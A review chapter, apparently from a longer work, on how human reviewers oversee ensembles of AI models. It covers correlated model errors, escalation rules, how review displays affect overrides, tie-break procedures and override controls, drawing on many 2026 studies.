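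*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to predict the errors of a true ensemble of three or five medical image classifiers. For each scan, the program averages the classifiers' probabilities. From that average it calculates the probability of the most likely diagnosis and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible diagnoses. A small neural network learns how these two numbers relate to the ensemble's errors on scans with known diagnoses. New scans with a high predicted chance of error go to a clinician.

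To set the threshold τ, the operator chooses a target accuracy for the accepted scans and a target share of scans to reject. The program then minimises

$$w_A\max(0,\,A_{\text{target}}-A(\tau)) + w_R\,|R_{\text{target}}-R(\tau)| + w_E\,E(\tau)$$

where A is the accuracy on accepted scans, R is the share rejected, E is the error in the predicted probabilities, and the weights w say how much each matters. The experiments aimed for 99% accuracy and 5% rejection. Of the six datasets with detailed results, the five-member ensemble reached 99% on three. On a small set of head scans it reached only 92.9%, while rejecting 6.7%. The formula trades the targets off against each other, so an operator who needs 99% accuracy can't rely on it to deliver that.

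Across twelve datasets, the method reduced the error rate, averaged over all shares of accepted scans, by 68.2% compared with rejecting scans on confidence alone. Nguyen Hong and colleagues credit this partly to disagreement among the members, but their second number is a poor measure of disagreement. Because it is calculated from the members' averaged probabilities, it is the same whether the members contradict each other or are all equally unsure. With only two possible diagnoses, it can be calculated from the first number and adds no information. The gains may be real, but they are weak evidence that disagreement produced them. No clinicians took part, so the experiments don't show how many of the rejected scans a person would have got right.

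### Reviewing part of a case

A reviewer can check just part of an output instead of all of it. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, calculated which parts of a case are most worth a person's time. They used 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, to help predict the average overall score from human reviewers. Their experiments used one AI model at a time, not an ensemble.

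In the simplest version of their rule, the value of asking a person about aspect j is

$$R_j = \beta_j^2\,\operatorname{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

Here $H_j^{\perp}$ is the part of the human judgement that the AI scores can't predict, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part affects the overall score. If a model always rates clarity one point too high, human review of clarity adds nothing, because a program can subtract the point. Human review may add a lot for originality if the model gives nearly every paper the same originality score while people's scores vary.

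Predictions based on GPT-5-mini's scores and human judgements on three aspects were off by an average of 0.475 points on a 10-point scale. The average error was 0.481 with human judgements on all ten aspects and no AI scores, and about 0.70 with the AI scores alone. Two other ways of choosing aspects did much worse. With two aspects, choosing those where the AI and the reviewers were expected to differ most added 0.08 to 0.14 points of error. Choosing by importance alone was often worse than choosing at random.

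The rule picked the same three aspects for every paper (the evidence for the claims, originality and significance), so a fixed checklist would have done equally well. The results are also probably optimistic, because a model extracted the human judgements from the same published reviews that supplied the overall scores to be predicted. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects recovered 89% to 95% of the benefit of all ten, compared with 94% to 98% when the judgements and scores came from the same reviews.

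The same idea could apply to long combined outputs. In the insurance example, the editor might check only the advice on the budget. But a rule like this misses problems that rarely come up. The rule never selected ethics, which fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always check, whatever the rule selects.

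### When all the models make the same mistake

Escalating on disagreement fails when the members agree on a wrong answer. How much this matters depends on how their errors overlap. Suppose five models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least three of them err, which has a probability of

$$10(0.2)^3(0.8)^2 + 5(0.2)^4(0.8) + (0.2)^5 = 0.058$$

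All five are wrong together on only 0.03% of questions.

Now suppose that all five models fail together on 10% of questions and make independent errors on the rest. To keep the same 80% accuracy, each must be wrong on one-ninth of the remaining questions, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The majority is wrong on about 1.2% of the remaining questions, and so on 11.0% of all questions.

| | Independent errors | Shared failure on 10% |
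|---|---|---|
| Majority is wrong | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Members disagree | 67.2% | 40.1% |
| Wrong when members disagree | 8.6% | 2.6% |
| Wrong when members are unanimous | 0.1% | 16.7% |
| Share of errors that are unanimous | 0.6% | 90.6% |

When the models' errors are independent, a perfect reviewer who checked every disagreement would remove almost all the errors but would have to review two-thirds of the questions. When the models share failures, the same reviewer would check 40% of the questions and lower the error rate only from 11.0% to 10.0%. Reviewing the same number of questions at random would lower it to 6.6%.

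Language models share many errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models got a question from the MATH benchmark wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. To test whether shared knowledge explained such patterns, they also showed models strings of random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice was correct, but the correlation between some pairs of models' choices still reached 0.35. Varying the randomness of a model's sampling didn't help much either, because it changed the model's most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

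Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts the average correlation φ among k voters into an equivalent number of independent votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

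For this panel the result is 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of models with the same correlation would count as only 1/φ, or 2.6, votes.

The five models with shared failures in the example have an error correlation of 0.44, close to Kohli's figure, but a much smaller share of Kohli's errors were unanimous. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. That leaves about 29 unanimous errors out of 280 in total, or about one in ten, compared with nine in ten in the example. In the Colombian law test, the 15-model vote was wrong on 15.7% of questions, but all 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6%, so at most about a tenth of the vote's errors were unanimous.

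The example shows how badly disagreement can fail as a signal for review, but it doesn't describe a typical panel. In a large panel, at least one model usually disagrees with a wrong answer. However, at least one also disagrees with many right answers, and in Kohli's study, escalating every item with any disagreement would have meant reviewing 681 of the 1,000.

An operator can't tell from the average correlation which situation applies. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that two sets of models with identical accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often every model is wrong. In a test of 67 models, every model failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The models may have given different wrong answers to some of these problems,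 and escalating on disagreement would then have flagged them. But a reviewer who only chose among the models' answers could not have corrected any of the 17.

### Catching errors that no member disputes

One remedy is to combine more varied models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate. Replacing models with more accurate ones may therefore make the remaining errors more alike.

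Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much variety helps when two models judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With error rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.44, both models accept 11.0% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.34 reduces this to 9.4%. Lowering the error rates to 15% instead reduces it to 7.9%.

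Gorbett and colleagues read each model's judgements from its internal activity as well as its written answers. With one way of reading that activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, joint acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The fact that a model comes from a different developer is therefore a weak reason to add it to the group.

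Mixing models seems to help when it doesn't reduce accuracy. Chen found that a mixed ensemble beat repeated answers from one model when answer quality was matched. Jiang replaced two of the five Qwen agents with a smaller Llama model, and the vote count's AUROC on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 0.798 to 0.881. The mixed team disagreed less often, but its disagreements predicted errors better.

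Programs can also look for shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims, a program can detect that they share an error without an answer key. For the models' written answers, up to 37% of the claims that a pair accepted were false, and the check could establish that at least 11% were. It can't detect the error when models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. A detector trained on the models' internal activity reached an AUROC of 0.82 at identifying these false agreements on familiar datasets, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

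*VeriHarness* (2026) describes a program that tests the points on which several attempts agree against outside evidence. It recalculates figures from the raw data, checks shared interpretations against the source file, and looks for requirements that every attempt overlooked. These checks add information that another vote would not, although the program's choice of which points are worth testing is still a guess.

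In *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues propose treating predicted consensus as a warning sign that calls for evidence or human review, but they did not test it as an escalation rule. Used alone, it could overwhelm reviewers, since models also agree on most easy questions.

With random audits of unanimous outputs, nobody has to guess where the shared errors are. Tan and colleagues similarly recommend full human review of a random fraction of cases, to catch AI errors in the parts that nobody would otherwise check. In the five-model example, a sample of 50 unanimous outputs would contain about eight errors if the models shared failures, and probably none if their errors were independent. Even a small audit could therefore show that escalating only disagreements was missing most of the mistakes, provided the reviewer didn't make the same ones.

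A small audit of unanimous outputs can't rule out a serious problem. If a reviewer finds no errors in 50 of them, the true error rate could still be about 6%, at 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 lowers that limit to about 1%. A reviewer with 60 checks a day could reach 300 in a month by using ten a day for unanimous outputs and the other 50 for the cases with the highest risk scores. The reviewer can correct only the few errors that appear in the sample, but if the audit finds many, the operator can move more of the daily checks to unanimous outputs, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm.

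## What the reviewer sees before deciding

What the system shows a reviewer influences which outputs the reviewer overrides. In the lease example, three models output that the tenant can leave early and two output that the tenant can't. The system could present this split in at least four ways.

The simplest display shows only the combined output, such as "the tenant can leave." It takes seconds to read and keeps the reviewer's attention on the lease instead of the models. It also hides the vote count, which might influence the reviewer more than it should.

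A second display also shows each model's separate answer, which the combined output leaves out. The reviewer can see that the vote was, say, 3–2, give more weight to a model with a good record, and adopt the minority's answer if it looks better.

A third display adds explanations. Unlike a bare verdict, an explanation gives the reviewer something to check. For example, if model D cites a clause that forbids early departure, the reviewer can look up that clause.

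The fourth option is to show nothing from the models until the reviewer has read the lease and recorded a judgment. People who have already seen an answer may look for reasons to agree with it. An answer that the reviewer and the models reach separately is better supported than one the reviewer endorses after seeing it on the screen. The drawback is that the reviewer has to do the whole job on every case.

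The main experiments each cover only part of this choice. Most of them used a single AI, so applying their results to an ensemble is an extrapolation.

### Showing the parts of one AI's assessment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) compared the first three displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, using one AI with several parts. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience buying or assessing used cars, whether the asking prices in 16 car listings were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the photos, the specifications and an AI verdict. Three automotive experts had set the right answers.

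GPT-5.1 gave three verdicts on each listing, one from the photos, one from the specifications, and an overall verdict from both together. Half of the participants saw only the overall verdict, and the other half saw all three. Within each half, some participants also got short explanations. The overall verdict came from a fresh query rather than from merging the other two, so it resembled a combined output only from the participants' point of view.

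The overall verdict was right on 75% of the listings. The table gives rescues and regressions as shares of all decisions.

| Display | Rescues | Regressions | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 10.9% | 24.2% | 61.8% |
| Overall and part verdicts | 9.1% | 20.9% | 63.1% |
| Overall verdict, explained | 10.0% | 21.1% | 63.9% |
| Overall and part verdicts, explained | 8.9% | 17.0% | 66.9% |

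With every display, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. Across all four displays, they overrode a right verdict in 20.8% of decisions and a wrong one in 9.7%. At 75% accuracy, the break-even condition requires a reviewer to be more than three times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to spoil a right one. Participants corrected 38.8% of the wrong verdicts and spoiled 27.7% of the right ones, a ratio of 1.4. Even with the fullest display, the ratio was 1.6.

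Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which, on average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

The fullest display did best mainly because people overrode less. Compared with showing the overall verdict alone, it cut regressions by 7.2 percentage points and rescues by 2.0. For accuracy alone, removing the override altogether would have helped more.

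### Agreement persuades, and conflict goes unused

The part verdicts had very different effects depending on whether they matched. The next table combines the displays with and without explanations.

| Photo and specification verdicts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agree, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Conflict, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
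| Conflict, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Seeing that the parts agreed made people more willing to accept the overall verdict, whether it was right or wrong. For every 1,000 listings on which the parts agreed, showing the agreement would prevent about 69 regressions and lose about 31 rescues. That would raise accuracy by 3.8 points, but the ratio of corrections to spoiled answers barely changes, from 1.28 to 1.25, so people were no better at telling good advice from bad.

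The gain therefore depends on the AI usually being right. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, showing agreement would lower accuracy once fewer than about 58% of the agreed verdicts were right. Even with 75% of them right, it would do net harm if missing an AI error were more than 2.2 times as harmful as overriding a right verdict.

Mishra and colleagues chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the parts agreed, which made agreement uninformative. Participants had no way of knowing this, and nobody told them afterwards which of their decisions were right. The experiment shows that people give weight to agreement without evidence that they should, which is dangerous when the models in an ensemble share errors. It can't show that people trust real agreement too much, because agreement in a real ensemble is usually informative.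 Kohli's nine models, for example, were right more often when they were unanimous, so some extra trust in a unanimous answer is reasonable.

A warning might not be enough to prevent this. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier psychological research in which people gave extra weight to sources that agreed only because they relied on one another. The participants did so even after the researchers told them to disregard support that wasn't independent.

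The small effect of visible conflict is harder to explain. The screen didn't show what a conflict meant for the verdict's reliability. The photo assessment also tended to rate prices as reasonable, so participants may have discounted it. Some participants may not have read the part verdicts, but the researchers did not record this. The correction rates are also imprecise, because the pool contained only eight wrong verdicts with agreement and eight with conflict.

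Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they conflict. This would avoid the extra deference that agreement produced, but regular users might soon learn that a missing breakdown means the parts agreed. Nobody in the study used such a display.

### What explanations add

Explanations had a more favourable effect than the part verdicts. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Corrections of wrong advice fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be chance. The odds of a right final decision were 16% higher with an explanation, although the 95% interval runs from no effect to 33% higher.

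The effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. This is consistent with explanations making people slightly more trusting of all advice. The data do not show that explanations helped people spot errors. If they had, people should have corrected wrong advice more often.

These explanations were one or two sentences long and supported the verdict they accompanied. The researchers barred language in the overall explanation that would reveal a conflict between the parts. A reviewer with a 3–2 vote on a lease would instead want to see the clause that the two sides read differently. Mishra and colleagues recommend testing explanations of the conflict itself. They also cite earlier work in which adding each model's reasons to a simple signal of disagreement could increase overreliance, so more detail about a dispute won't necessarily help.

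An explanation is more useful when it points to something the reviewer can check. The reviewer can look in the document to see whether "Clause 14 forbids leaving in the first year" is true, whereas "The mileage is low for the price" only supports a conclusion.

### Panels of three and five AIs

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested advice from several AIs. Their 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, each did one of three tasks: predicting whether an American earned more than $50,000 in about 1994, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a partner again.

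On each of 50 cases, participants first recorded their own answer. They then saw advice with explanations from one, three or five AIs, one at a time, and gave a final answer. Participants had to combine the advice themselves. The AIs were decision trees, simple programs that sort cases through a series of questions, and each was right on exactly 70% of the cases. GPT-4o turned their reasoning into prose explanations.

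Before seeing any advice, participants were right about 64% of the time. In the main comparison, which involved 260 of them, three AIs helped more than one in two of the tasks:

- On income, average final accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three.
- On dating, the median was 64% with one AI and 68% with three.
- On reoffending, panel size made no significant difference.

Five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task. The other 88 participants saw three AIs with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but these features changed neither accuracy nor how often people followed the panel.

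Tsuchiya and Baba also measured what people did when their first answer contradicted the panel's majority. Each cell below gives the averages for income, reoffending and dating, in that order.

| Panel's vote | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority | Switched from a wrong answer to a right majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 21%, 42%, 32% | 90%, 54%, 59% |
| 2–1 | 60%, 75%, 65% | 46%, 31%, 37% |
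| 5–0 | 20%, 58%, 44% | 99%, 68%, 63% |
| 4–1 | 51%, 50%, 62% | 80%, 35%, 43% |
| 3–2 | 68%, 84%, 67% | 31%, 22%, 24% |

When a panel of three AIs unanimously disagreed with them, people gave up most of their right answers, and in the income task they kept only about one in five. They were much more likely to keep their answers when one AI dissented, a significant difference in all three tasks. With panels of five, a single dissenter made no significant difference in any task. The only significant difference was in the income task, where people kept more of their right answers against a 3–2 majority than against a unanimous panel.

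Some of this deference was sensible, because unanimous panels were more accurate than divided ones. One participant said that repeated similar opinions felt pressuring, while another reasoned in terms of majority voting. The study can't separate the effect of seeing a unanimous vote from the effect of the case itself, since no group saw the same panel's advice with the votes hidden. Mishra and colleagues made that comparison, but with one AI rather than a panel.

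Dissent also has a drawback. The right-hand column shows that people who more often resist wrong majorities also more often resist right ones. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend highlighting minority views to prompt reflection, and accuracy improved in all three tasks after people saw 2–1 and 4–1 splits. But the improvement was measured against people's own first answers, so it doesn't show that they would have done worse had the dissent been hidden.

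### Why near-even splits did not help

After a 3–2 split, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first answers in any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and information overload. Confidence fell significantly in the income and reoffending tasks, and people mostly kept their first answers.

If each AI is right 70% of the time and errs independently, a 3–2 majority is right no more often than a single AI, because two of its votes cancel the two against it. The participant reads five explanations but gets only as much information as one provides. A 2–1 majority is just as reliable and requires reading only three. In practice, near-even splits also tend to occur on the hardest cases, where each vote is less reliable.

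The reported averages allow a rough check on whether people should have followed these narrow majorities. When a participant's first answer contradicted a 3–2 majority, the final answer was right 56% of the time on income, 45% on reoffending and 38% on dating. Combined with the last row of the table, these figures imply that the majority was right in only about a third of such cases on income, but in about two-thirds on the other two tasks. This estimate is crude because it treats averages over participants as if they described one person. If it is roughly right, people did well to ignore narrow majorities on income but gave them too little weight on reoffending and dating.

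This result is awkward for reviewers because a rule based on disagreement escalates near-even splits first. Seeing the five answers and the vote may not be enough for a reviewer to resolve those cases.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Other evidence suggests that people contribute more of their own judgment when they don't see the AI's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which one AI had low confidence, the kind a system would escalate. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI got right. On questions it got wrong, the only ones where a reviewer can correct the AI, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. The paper found no such gap when people answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers.

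Advice may also hide a reviewer's uncertainty. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 843 people in which advice cut the share of suspended judgments by 30 percentage points. The advice also lowered accuracy by 17 points, or 11 when the stakes were higher. A reviewer who must respond before seeing the combined output can record "I don't know", and the system can then send the case to someone else.

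Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also sees no advice, breaks the tie. With two possible answers, this gives the same result as a majority vote among one AI and two people, but the second person judges only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

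Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using ten existing datasets, so nobody worked under it. The datasets contained more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks that included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found in colonoscopies, and detecting deepfakes. They paired people who had judged the same case without advice, applied the rule, and compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. Each dataset used a single AI.

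The tie-break procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval of 3.73 to 5.27. The procedure needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. On average, 1,000 cases would take about 1,340 human judgments. Some of the gain therefore comes from extra labour, and the study did not test what a second advised person would have added to the ordinary procedure.

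### Why separate judgments did better

Berger and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which was developed to describe how well people distinguish a signal from noise. Here the signal is right advice and the noise is wrong advice. Let $p_H$ be a person's accuracy and $p_A$ the AI's. When the advice contradicts the person's own judgment, let h be the chance that the person adopts it if it is right, and f the chance if it is wrong. If people never change an answer that the AI agrees with, the accuracy of an advised person is

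$$p_Hp_A + p_H(1-p_A)(1-f) + (1-p_H)p_A\,h$$

The terms cover cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects the advice, and where the person rightly adopts it. Under the tie-break procedure, the second person settles the disagreements, so $p_H$ replaces both $1-f$ and $h$:

$$p_Hp_A + p_H(1-p_A)\,p_H + (1-p_H)p_A\,p_H$$

An advised person therefore needs to be good at judging advice, while a tie-breaker only needs to be good at the task. Across the ten datasets, when advice contradicted people's own answers, they adopted it in only 34% of cases where it was right and in 20% where it was wrong. If people are 70% accurate and the AI is 77% accurate, its average in these data, the formulas give an accuracy of 74.6% for advised people, which is lower than the AI alone, and 81.3% for the tie-break procedure.

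The theory separates two possible faults in how people use advice. With z converting a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, it defines

$$d' = z(h)-z(f), \qquad b = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(h)+z(f)]$$

The first number, d′, measures how well a person distinguishes right advice from wrong, and is zero if they can't. The second, b, measures reluctance to take any advice. Rates of 34% and 20% give a d′ of 0.43 and a b of 0.63, so people were poor at judging the advice and reluctant to change their minds. A more persuasive display might lower b, but only information about the case or the AI's reliability can raise d′.

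The model correctly predicted which procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. Its simple form assumes that people and AI err independently, but the same cases tended to mislead both. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, the tie-breaker sided with the first person in only 47% of cases.

This is the procedure's main weakness. Advised people who had been right kept their answer against wrong advice in 80% of cases. Tie-breakers did better only when the AI was right. They sided with it in 71% of those disagreements, whereas only 34% of advised people changed their minds. The tie-break procedure did better overall because the AI was right in more of the disagreements (21% of all cases, against 13% where it was wrong). On these averages, it would lose its advantage if accepting a wrong AI answer did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

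The tie-breaker's skill matters too. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, a tie-breaker from the most accurate third of people gave results 5.6 to 17 points better than advice did, depending on the first person's skill. A tie-breaker from the least accurate third gave results 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice did. An organisation with one senior specialist would do better to have that person break ties than make first judgments.

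Explaining the AI's advice seldom made people as accurate as the tie-break procedure. Berger and colleagues compared the procedure with 16 forms of assistance that included explanations or other information about the AI. The procedure was more accurate than 11 of them, about as accurate as two and less accurate than three. In the skin cancer study with explanations, dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice. The three forms of assistance that were more accurate than the procedure all came from a task in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Unaided, people were right 51% of the time, so the person breaking ties was practically guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The procedure's largest shortfall, 6 points, was against a display that showed the AI's answer and its accuracy.

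If the tie-break procedure were applied to an ensemble, the combined output would take the AI's place. People would probably find its errors harder to catch than a single model's, because the mistakes that remain after voting are mostly ones the models share. It is unclear whether the procedure would still outperform the alternatives.

These results also complicate the case for the fourth display. Recording a first judgment keeps the reviewer independent, but the same reviewer may then defend that judgment against good advice. Much of the benefit in Berger and colleagues' simulation came from having someone else settle the disagreement.

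### Letting the models discuss first

A system can ask the models to resolve a disagreement instead of showing it to the reviewer. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using pairs of models and 620 difficult multiple-choice questions. The two models had given different answers to each question, one of which was correct. Over up to five rounds, each model looked for the premise or step that caused the disagreement, then either kept its answer or adopted the other's. A judge read the discussion and chose the final answer.

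The judges were small language models, not people, so the experiment shows what might help a reviewer who knows much less than the members. The judges' accuracy figures below are averages over two pairs of models, two judges and three sets of questions.

| What the judge received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate in which neither model could change its answer | 49.2% |
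| Two separate answers with arguments | 57.0% |
| A discussion aimed at agreement | 62.1% |
| No judge: the better model's own answer | 64.6% |

Discussion beat debate by almost 13 points, but always using the better model would have done slightly better still. Discussion improved on separate answers for only one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, whose accuracy rose from 54.6% to 67.6%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.5%. GPT-4o changed its answer in most rounds, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, so that pair's results depended largely on Claude.

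The judge contributed very little. At least 96% of the discussions ended in agreement, and the judge accepted 605 of the 607 agreed answers in the runs where this was measured. So nearly all of its mistakes came from discussions where the models had agreed on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps. A reviewer who accepted agreed answers as readily would provide no protection against these traps.

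Human reviewers might be more sceptical, but Mishra and colleagues' participants became less so when they saw agreement. Discussion would also remove the disagreement that the system used to select the case. If the screen shows only the final consensus, a question that began with two opposing answers looks the same as one on which the models agreed from the start. The reviewer should at least be able to see the original answers, which models changed their answers, and why.

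Discussion was less useful to stronger judges. With the GPT-4o and Claude pair, the weakest judges did 6.3 points better with discussion than with debate, while the stronger ones did about 3 points worse. Experts may also learn more from two opposing arguments than from an agreed answer, but no experts took part.

### Matching the display to the case

When the ensemble is more accurate than its reviewers and no single error would be very harmful, Mishra and colleagues' results support using the fullest display, with separate answers and explanations, because it discouraged needless overrides. Using this display makes sense mainly for an organisation that must keep a person in the process, since allowing no overrides would have been more accurate.

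When reviewers audit unanimous outputs, the system should mix those outputs in with other cases and hide the vote until the reviewer has decided. These audits are meant to find errors that the models share, and visible agreement made people worse at correcting mistakes. If reviewers saw the vote first, an audit could find few errors because they had deferred to the models.

Tsuchiya and Baba's results support showing the reviewer each model's answer when one model disagrees with a clear majority, and making the dissenting argument easy to find. Three models are enough for this. With a larger ensemble, the reviewer could see the strongest argument on each side instead of every answer.

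Cases where the models split almost evenly are better candidates for separate human judgments. The first reviewer would answer without seeing the models' work. If that answer differed from the combined output, a second reviewer, preferably more skilled, would decide. The second reviewer would probably be busier than expected from Berger and colleagues' figures, because those figures cover easy cases as well as hard ones.

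If accepting a wrong output would be much worse than rejecting a right one, the advised reviewer should keep the final decision. In Berger and colleagues' data, advised people kept their right answers against wrong advice far more often than tie-breakers confirmed such answers. The fake hotel reviews showed that the case is different for reviewers who can barely do the task unaided. Such reviewers would benefit more from knowing how accurate the ensemble is on similar cases.

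All the experiments with separate human judgments used questions with short answers. An editor reviewing a full report on insurance can't write their own version first, but could list what a good answer must contain, such as a realistic price for the cover, before opening the combined output. The list would take a few minutes to write and might make an omission easier to notice, since the editor would be comparing the text with the list instead of judging whether it reads well.

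## Override controls, defaults and time limits

A reviewer who disagrees with a combined output can act only through the controls the system provides. If the editor in the insurance example has only a "reject" button, they can stop the answer but can't correct its budget advice. An interface can offer six main kinds of action.

| Action | Final output | Cases affected |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | The combined output if accepted; a fallback or nothing if rejected | One |
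| Choose a member's answer | That member's answer | One |
| Write a new answer | The reviewer's own answer | One |
| Change a member's weight | The result of a new calculation | One, or all later ones |
| Send the case back | A new combined output | One |
| Withhold any answer | A notice that there is no answer | One |

Rejecting the answer to a yes-or-no question amounts to giving the other answer, but with any other question, someone still has to supply a replacement. Accepting an output takes one click, even if the reviewer hasn't read it.

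Choosing a member's answer is quick, but it can't help when every member is wrong. It can also discard good material. If the editor adopts Gemini's whole report for its budget passage, the editor loses the points that only the other two models made.

Writing a new answer is the most direct way to correct an error that all the models share, but the new answer may be worse. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested whether people ignore a single AI adviser because they worry about how others see them. The treated group followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They replaced advice they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right about 25% of the time.

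Changing a member's weight can do the most lasting damage. In the lease example, a reviewer who thinks D misread the lease could set D's weight to zero, which would change the weighted vote from "no" to "yes". If the setting stays in place, D's vote also won't count on any later question, although D is the most accurate of the five. If the members' errors are independent, the weighted vote is right 81.5% of the time with D and 72.0% without it.

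Sending a case back to the models works best when the reviewer adds information they lacked, such as a broker's quote. Without new information, the models may repeat the same error or change a right answer to a wrong one, as Llama did when it reconsidered its answers to the reading questions. If the reviewer's note hints at the expected answer, the models may adopt it, and their agreement then adds no evidence that the answer is right.

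Withholding a wrong answer prevents the harm it would do, but the user still lacks the right one. Reviewers may also withhold answers too rarely. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, monetary stakes made people who saw AI advice somewhat more willing to suspend judgment, but still less willing than people who saw no AI advice.

### Undo and visible control

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes interventions, which end after one case or a set time, from reconfigurations, which change the system permanently. Turning a knob on an office coffee machine to add water to one cup is an intervention, because the next person still gets the usual amount. Herrmann also describes truck drivers who switch off an automatic braking system near motorway entrances, where it brakes unnecessarily,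 and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time and signals when it resumes.

A weight change made during a review could likewise lapse when the case closes. Someone responsible for the whole system could make it permanent after testing it on past questions. Herrmann treats frequent, similar interventions as a sign that the system needs reconfiguring.

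Herrmann's requirements include that users should be able to end an intervention quickly and undo its effects. To make undoing possible in an ensemble, the system has to keep the original combined output and the members' answers after an override. Undoing an override can't recall a payment or advice that a customer has already followed, so a short delay before the override is released may be more useful.

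The interface must also always show how the person and the system share control, and any change must be visible to everyone it affects. For example, when a homeowner cancels a smart-home alarm, the security service must be able to verify that the homeowner did it. In an ensemble, a second reviewer should be able to see whether a colleague has already replaced the answer and whether the system is still holding it.

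Herrmann also asks for controls that are easy to reach, enough information to judge an intervention's likely effects, and a record of each intervention and the reasons for it. Herrmann bases these requirements on design principles and worked examples, and acknowledges that they were not derived from empirical studies and that no complete interface of this kind exists yet to test.

### Making overrides take more effort

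Designers can make overriding harder by requiring a written reason, a confirmation or a second person's signature. If this deters good and bad overrides in the same proportion, it only shrinks their net effect. For example, if a reviewer's overrides improve accuracy, halving both the errors they fix and the errors they introduce would also halve the improvement. The extra effort helps if overrides were doing more harm than good, or if it makes reviewers better at choosing when to override.

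Requiring written reasons improved people's choices in an experiment reported in *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026). Students on a data science course wrote short research proposals, and GPT-4.1 suggested eight revisions to each. Four suggestions were sound. The researchers designed the other four to be flawed, for example by citing invented references or recommending irrelevant data. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion, and 64 others also had to give a written reason for every decision.

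| | No reasons | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |

The small rise for sound suggestions could be due to chance. If each rejection counts as an override, students without reasons overrode flawed suggestions 1.8 times as often as sound ones, and students with reasons did so 4.2 times as often. By the break-even condition, overrides by students without reasons would do more harm than good once the AI was right more than about 65% of the time. For students with reasons, the threshold would be about 81%. These thresholds assume that students would behave the same way with fewer flawed suggestions, which the experiment did not test.

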